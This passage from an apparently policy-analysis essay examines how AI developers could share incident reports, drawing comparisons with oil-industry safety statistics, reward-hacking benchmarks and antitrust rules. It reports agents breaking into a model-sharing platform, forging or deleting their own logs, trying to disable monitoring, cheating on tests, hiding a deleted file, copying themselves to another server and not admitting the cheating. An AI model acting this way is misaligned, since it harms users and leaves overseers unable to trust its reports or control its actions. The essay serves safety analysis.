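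The association could instead publish a less precise total. But to hide whether Alder had 30 incidents or 10, the total would have to be uncertain by about 20, and readers couldn't then tell a year with 50 incidents from one with 30. The same error would change IOGP's total by less than 1%, because its members reported roughly 2,900 recordable injuries in 2025.

### Accounts that give the company away

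Written accounts are even harder to make anonymous. Anyone who now reads an unsigned account of agents breaking into a model-sharing platform will know that the agents were OpenAI's.

Removing the victim from an account would not be enough to hide the developer. Few companies could run 1,200 agents on a hacking test at once, so the number alone narrows the list of possible developers. If Elm is the only developer whose agent works inside a messaging app, an account of that agent ordering the wrong medicine points to Elm even without its name. Engineers who have studied a model's style may also recognise it from quotations of its written reasoning.

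A near miss inside a developer's laboratory is much easier to disguise. If one of Fir's agents tries to switch off its monitoring during a test and an engineer stops it, there is no victim and no news report. Fir can describe what the agent tried without mentioning any product. Anonymity also works best for near misses in oil and gas, but AI developers have more to gain from it in these cases because outsiders would otherwise never hear of the event.

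### What a trusted outsider can fix

The Forum shares accounts only among its members, which keeps them from the public but not from the other five members, the companies best placed to use them commercially. The Forum's executive director advised Congress to strengthen existing channels rather than create new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He has an interest in that advice, though he is probably right about the speed. Still, a new body could read each company's report with the name on it and pass on only the lesson, which a meeting of rivals can't do.

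The investigation of the July break-in suggests how this could work. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for their experiments. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted.

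This gave other developers far more detail than OpenAI's first announcement. However, OpenAI had named itself before METR arrived, so the investigation did not test whether an outsider can keep a company anonymous. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, and earlier incidents during training were out of scope.

Using a third party wouldn't prevent this subtraction either, because it can protect only the figures it doesn't publish. If METR collected the six developers' figures and published a total of 50, Birch could still subtract its own 8 to get the other five's combined total of 42.

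### What to divide by

Even if the developers trusted the association with their numbers, Alder's 30 incidents and Birch's 8 would not show which company's agents behave better, because Alder's agents do more work. IOGP solves this problem by dividing incidents by hours worked, which is reasonably fair because people work at roughly similar speeds.

The closest equivalent to hours worked would be agent-hours, the time that agents spend running. But if a developer moved its agents to hardware that ran them twice as fast, they would do the same work in half the time, and its incident rate per agent-hour would double without any change in how they behaved. Agents can also spend hours waiting for a program to finish.

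Tasks are closer to what customers care about. But one task may be correcting a line of code, and another may be building a whole program over a week. A developer could also halve its rate by counting each large task as two smaller ones.

Tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, have the advantage that developers already count them for billing. But models differ in how they divide up text and in how much they write before they act. If two models misbehaved equally often per task, the wordier one would look safer because it would have fewer incidents per token.

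The choice can completely change who looks safest. Suppose that three of the invented developers did the following amounts of agent work.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 30 | 8 | 6 |
| Agent-hours (millions) | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Tasks (millions) | 150 | 80 | 40 |
| Tokens (trillions) | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | **0.30** | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 0.20 | **0.10** | 0.15 |
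| Incidents per trillion tokens | 0.50 | 0.80 | **0.30** |

Alder has the lowest rate per hour, Birch the lowest per task and Cedar the lowest per token. Cedar's agents run on fast hardware and process 2 million tokens an hour, about four times as many as Birch's. Birch's customers give it mostly small jobs, so it completes many tasks. If each developer chose its own measure, each could advertise its agents as the safest.

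IOGP has a mild version of this problem with aircraft, so it collects both the number of flights and the hours flown. Accidents tend to happen at take-off and landing, so an operator with many short flights looks worse per hour than per flight. An AI association could likewise use more than one measure. It could also count the actions that can do damage, such as deleting files, making payments or connecting to someone else's system. This would be closer to real exposure than any of the three measures above, but developers would first have to agree on which actions to count.

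### Nothing as clear as a death

The numerator is just as hard to agree on. Oil and gas companies all count deaths the same way, and lost days of work in nearly the same way. AI incidents have no common unit of harm, because one may expose medical records, another may delete a program, and a third may harm nobody but show that an agent will deceive its supervisors.

Two public lists of incidents measure severity quite differently. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involved both.

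*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, sorts 3,607 user reports by the damage done. It rates 41% as negligible and 3% (121 reports) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. An AI classifier did the sorting and nobody has verified the reports, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

Suppose one agent secretly copies itself to another server, and an engineer deletes the copy an hour later. Another agent misunderstands an instruction, wipes a hospital's appointment records and immediately admits it. METR's scale would rank the copying as much worse, and the scale based on damage would do the opposite. Both rankings are reasonable because the scales measure different things. An association would have to record both before it could add up reports from several companies.

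Developers also have to notice an incident before they can count it. A rigger knows when he has broken his leg, but an agent that exceeds its permissions may leave no sign. Asking the agent doesn't help much. CyberScoop reported that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models failed to admit that they were cheating, and fewer than half called the behaviour wrong when a user challenged them. Logs are more reliable, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face extensively researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts. METR found that they developed working ways to fake the record of which tools they had used.

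A careful developer could therefore report more incidents than a careless one with worse agents. If Birch detects 8 of its 10 incidents and Elm detects 2 of its 20, Elm will report a quarter as many incidents as Birch despite having had twice as many. IOGP has a similar problem with minor injuries, but much less so with deaths.

### Gray Swan's tests

Outsiders can get around several of these problems by giving every model the same test. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety and security of AI models, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's automatic checks while defeating its purpose. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

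Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
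|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of the models get the same scenarios, so they can be compared without first agreeing whether to count agent-hours or tokens. Each model is named in the results, and no developer can improve its score by failing to notice its own incidents. IOGP can't offer a comparison like this because it can't give 58 oil companies identical drilling conditions for a year.

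The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but the differences near the top are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers almost the whole range between GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon.

The results are also for individual models rather than companies. Google's two models in the table, Neon and 3.8 Flash, scored 8.0% and 62.8%. If customers gave nine-tenths of their work to Neon and the rest to 3.8 Flash, the average would be about 13%. With an even split it would be 35%. Only Google knows the real split, so even with a good outside test, a company-wide average would require the developer's own data.

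Test results may not carry over to real use either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. A low cheating rate among agents tested separately is therefore only weak evidence that hundreds of agents will rarely cheat once they find a way to talk to each other, as OpenAI's did in July.

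There is also some doubt about detection. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that testers usually depend on people or AI judges to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but it probably misses cheating that uses other loopholes.

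According to Faisal, Gray Swan funds the public tests itself and has written rules on conflicts of interest, but it earns some of its income by privately testing models for the companies that make them. Other testers should be able to check its general findings. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests, so the behaviour isn't limited to Gray Swan's scenarios.

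These tests measure how models tend to behave. They don't show how many incidents occurred in a given year or what caused them, so developers would still have to share accounts of their own incidents.

### What a report can leave out

In the institute's tests, more capable models were no more likely to cheat. Its researchers think the cheating results from developers' training and alignment techniques, CyberScoop reported. If so, the most useful part of an incident report may be the description of how the developer trained the model, which is also what its rivals would most like to know.

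An account of an AI failure could reveal what an unreleased model can do, how its developer trained it, or how to attack it. Oil companies rarely face this conflict between sharing incident reports and keeping secrets, since a crane accident, for example, reveals little that they need to protect.

Editors can remove some of this without losing the lesson, but not all of it.

| Detail | Can an editor remove it? |
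|---|---|
| Names of the company, model and customers | Yes, readers can take the same precaution without them |
| Exact date, size of the model, general test scores | Usually |
| The weakness in the test environment | No, but it is seldom a valuable secret |
| Training method | Only if it did not help to cause the failure |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Only in part, since readers need to know what to defend against |
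| Exact text of an attack | From a public version, but not from one that engineers will use for testing |

Much of the July break-in falls in the upper half of the table. Another developer wouldn't need to know which model was involved, or how OpenAI had trained it, to check whether isolated agents can leave each other messages in its own test systems.

Details about training are harder to remove without losing the lesson. Suppose Damson's agents begin tampering with software tests because Damson rewarded them for every test passed and never checked how they had passed it. If an editor cuts the part about rewards, readers learn only that some agents tampered with tests, which they already knew could happen. Damson might agree to describe the general mistake and withhold the exact reward formula. But if the formula itself caused the problem, Damson couldn't explain the cause without revealing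 the formula.

Once a model is on sale, rivals can test its abilities themselves, so Damson has less commercial reason to hide them. But if Damson waits months to disclose that agents can fake a record of their own actions, another developer may spend those months trusting logs that it shouldn't.

A working attack is different because it becomes more dangerous as more people read it. The Frontier Model Forum expects that some of the safety tools it produces will be too sensitive to publish, and that it will distribute them through its sharing arrangement. Restricted sharing makes sense for the text of a jailbreak, since engineers need the exact wording to test it on another model. A smaller developer outside the group could at least get a warning about the type of attack.

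Developers may also worry that rivals could use full transcripts to copy their models' abilities. Meserole describes how companies can do this by training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, without copying its safeguards. The transcripts from one incident would probably contain too little text for this, but a developer may still hesitate to give its rivals the complete records of hundreds of agents.

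### How competition law treats shared data

Developers also have to consider competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, where the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it. It forbids rivals to agree on prices. It can also forbid them to exchange information, because companies that can see each other's prices may stop undercutting each other even without an agreement.

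For nearly three decades, the two agencies had a rule of thumb for surveys of prices and wages in health care. DOJ and FTC's *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* promised not to challenge a survey, except in extraordinary circumstances, if it met these conditions:

- a third party, such as a trade association, ran it
- the data were more than three months old
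- at least five providers contributed to each published statistic
- no provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic
- nobody could identify a particular provider's prices or wages from the results

The agencies called this a safety zone. A survey outside it was not automatically illegal, but the agencies would weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. The FTC applied the same framework to other industries in 2014, according to *To Share or Not to Share* (2023), an article by the law firm WilmerHale.

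The safety zone covered prices and wages, not accidents, so it never applied to a scheme like IOGP's, but it is still a useful test of whether companies can be identified from a published figure. IOGP's worldwide results for 2020 would have passed the numerical tests easily, with 48 contributors, none above 11% of the hours. The six invented developers' combined incident figures would have failed because Alder had 60% of the incidents. Any statistic that two of the six declined to supply would also have failed, because only four contributors would remain.

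The DOJ withdrew its support in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, a DOJ official, had argued that an exchange run by a third party can do as much harm as a direct one, and that new algorithms and AI make old data more valuable to competitors. McDermott's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* explains that she also said having five contributors does not guarantee an exchange is harmless, especially if together they hold a large share of the market. This last point applies directly to the leading AI developers.

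The FTC and the DOJ have not replaced the safety zone. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They later asked the public what new guidance should cover, including data sharing, with comments due by 24 April 2026. They were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). For now, they judge each exchange on its own facts.

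The best clue to their current thinking is the Agri Stats case. Agri Stats collected prices, costs and output from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them detailed reports. The DOJ alleged that processors could work out their rivals' prices from the supposedly anonymous data and raise their own. It filed a proposed settlement in May 2026. *What the DOJ Agri Stats Settlement Means for Healthcare Information Exchanges*, by Maniscalco, Dang and Stargard, compares the settlement with the old rule.

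| | Safety zone (withdrawn 2023) | Proposed Agri Stats settlement (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors to each figure | At least 5 | At least 3 |
| Largest contributor's share | At most 25% | At most 70% |
| Age of data | More than 3 months | 45 days on average, 90 days for production decisions |
| Lists of participants and rankings | No specific rule | Banned |
| Who can get the results | No specific rule | Any buyer, on reasonable terms |

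The limits on contributors and shares apply to reports that cover at least half of US sales. Alder's 60% would meet them. But the settlement concerns one company with a history of alleged violations, and it is no guarantee that the same arrangement is lawful for anyone else. IOGP publishes both a list of participants and a table ranked by injury rate. Publishing both would be a problem if the table contained meat prices, but injury rates are much less useful for fixing prices.

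AI incident counts should be fairly safe to share for the same reason. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the agencies have also suggested that well-designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats are unlikely to raise concerns. That would seem to cover information about most jailbreaks.

The amounts of work that go with the counts are more sensitive. Agent-hours, tasks and tokens show how much each developer is selling, and output was among the data that Agri Stats exchanged. Publishing only the rates might not keep these amounts secret. If Alder's rivals know that it had 30 incidents at a rate of 0.50 per trillion tokens, they can calculate that it processed 60 trillion tokens. Reports could also reveal when a developer plans to release its next model.

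Coordinating a slowdown in AI development is a separate question from sharing safety data, but officials may not always distinguish them. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown, and that the Trump administration called this "moat-digging". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Sharing accounts of past incidents requires no such exemption, but an association that also discussed release schedules would invite suspicion of everything else it did.

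Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption even for safety, partly because industries have often used safety as a pretext for shutting out competitors. But many wanted guidance from the agencies. A company can already ask the DOJ for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under both antitrust law and export controls.

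### How an AI scheme would have to differ from IOGP's

With so few contributors, an AI association should not publish a table that lists companies by code. It should also withhold any total that comes from fewer than five developers or mostly from one. These rules would leave few statistics to publish in the early years, so the association would mainly publish written lessons. Customers who wanted to compare developers would do better with outside tests such as Gray Swan's.

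The association could reasonably drop anonymity when an incident harms someone outside the company. Readers will usually identify the developer anyway, and a named account can include details that an editor would otherwise have to cut. It could keep anonymity for near misses inside a laboratory, where anonymity works.

Staff who don't work for any of the members would need to hold the original reports and the records of how much work each developer's agents did. They could calculate rates for each type of work and tell a developer privately how it compares with the rest, as long as the comparison didn't identify a rival. When they published an account, they could state whether the developer had removed anything important, as METR did. A common guide would have to specify that an attack by 700 agents counts as one incident, with the number of agents recorded separately, and that overreach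 and damage get separate scores.

A report could go out in stages. A short warning would reach every developer, including small ones, within days and would describe the weakness without the text of any attack. Security engineers who needed the exact text could get it under stricter terms. Details of an unreleased model's capabilities could wait until the model is released, unless other developers needed them sooner to protect themselves.

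More contributors would help with both anonymity and competition law. Cloud providers and businesses that run agents could report too, raising the number from six to dozens. To avoid counting the same incident twice, they would need a rule such as having whoever runs the agent report the incident, much as IOGP has the operator of a shared field report for all of its owners. Many of these businesses would use the same few models, however, so a figure from fifty companies could still mostly reflect incidents involving Alder's models. The association would therefore have to apply its limits to developers as well as to the reporting companies. It could submit that design to the DOJ for a business review letter before collecting any data.
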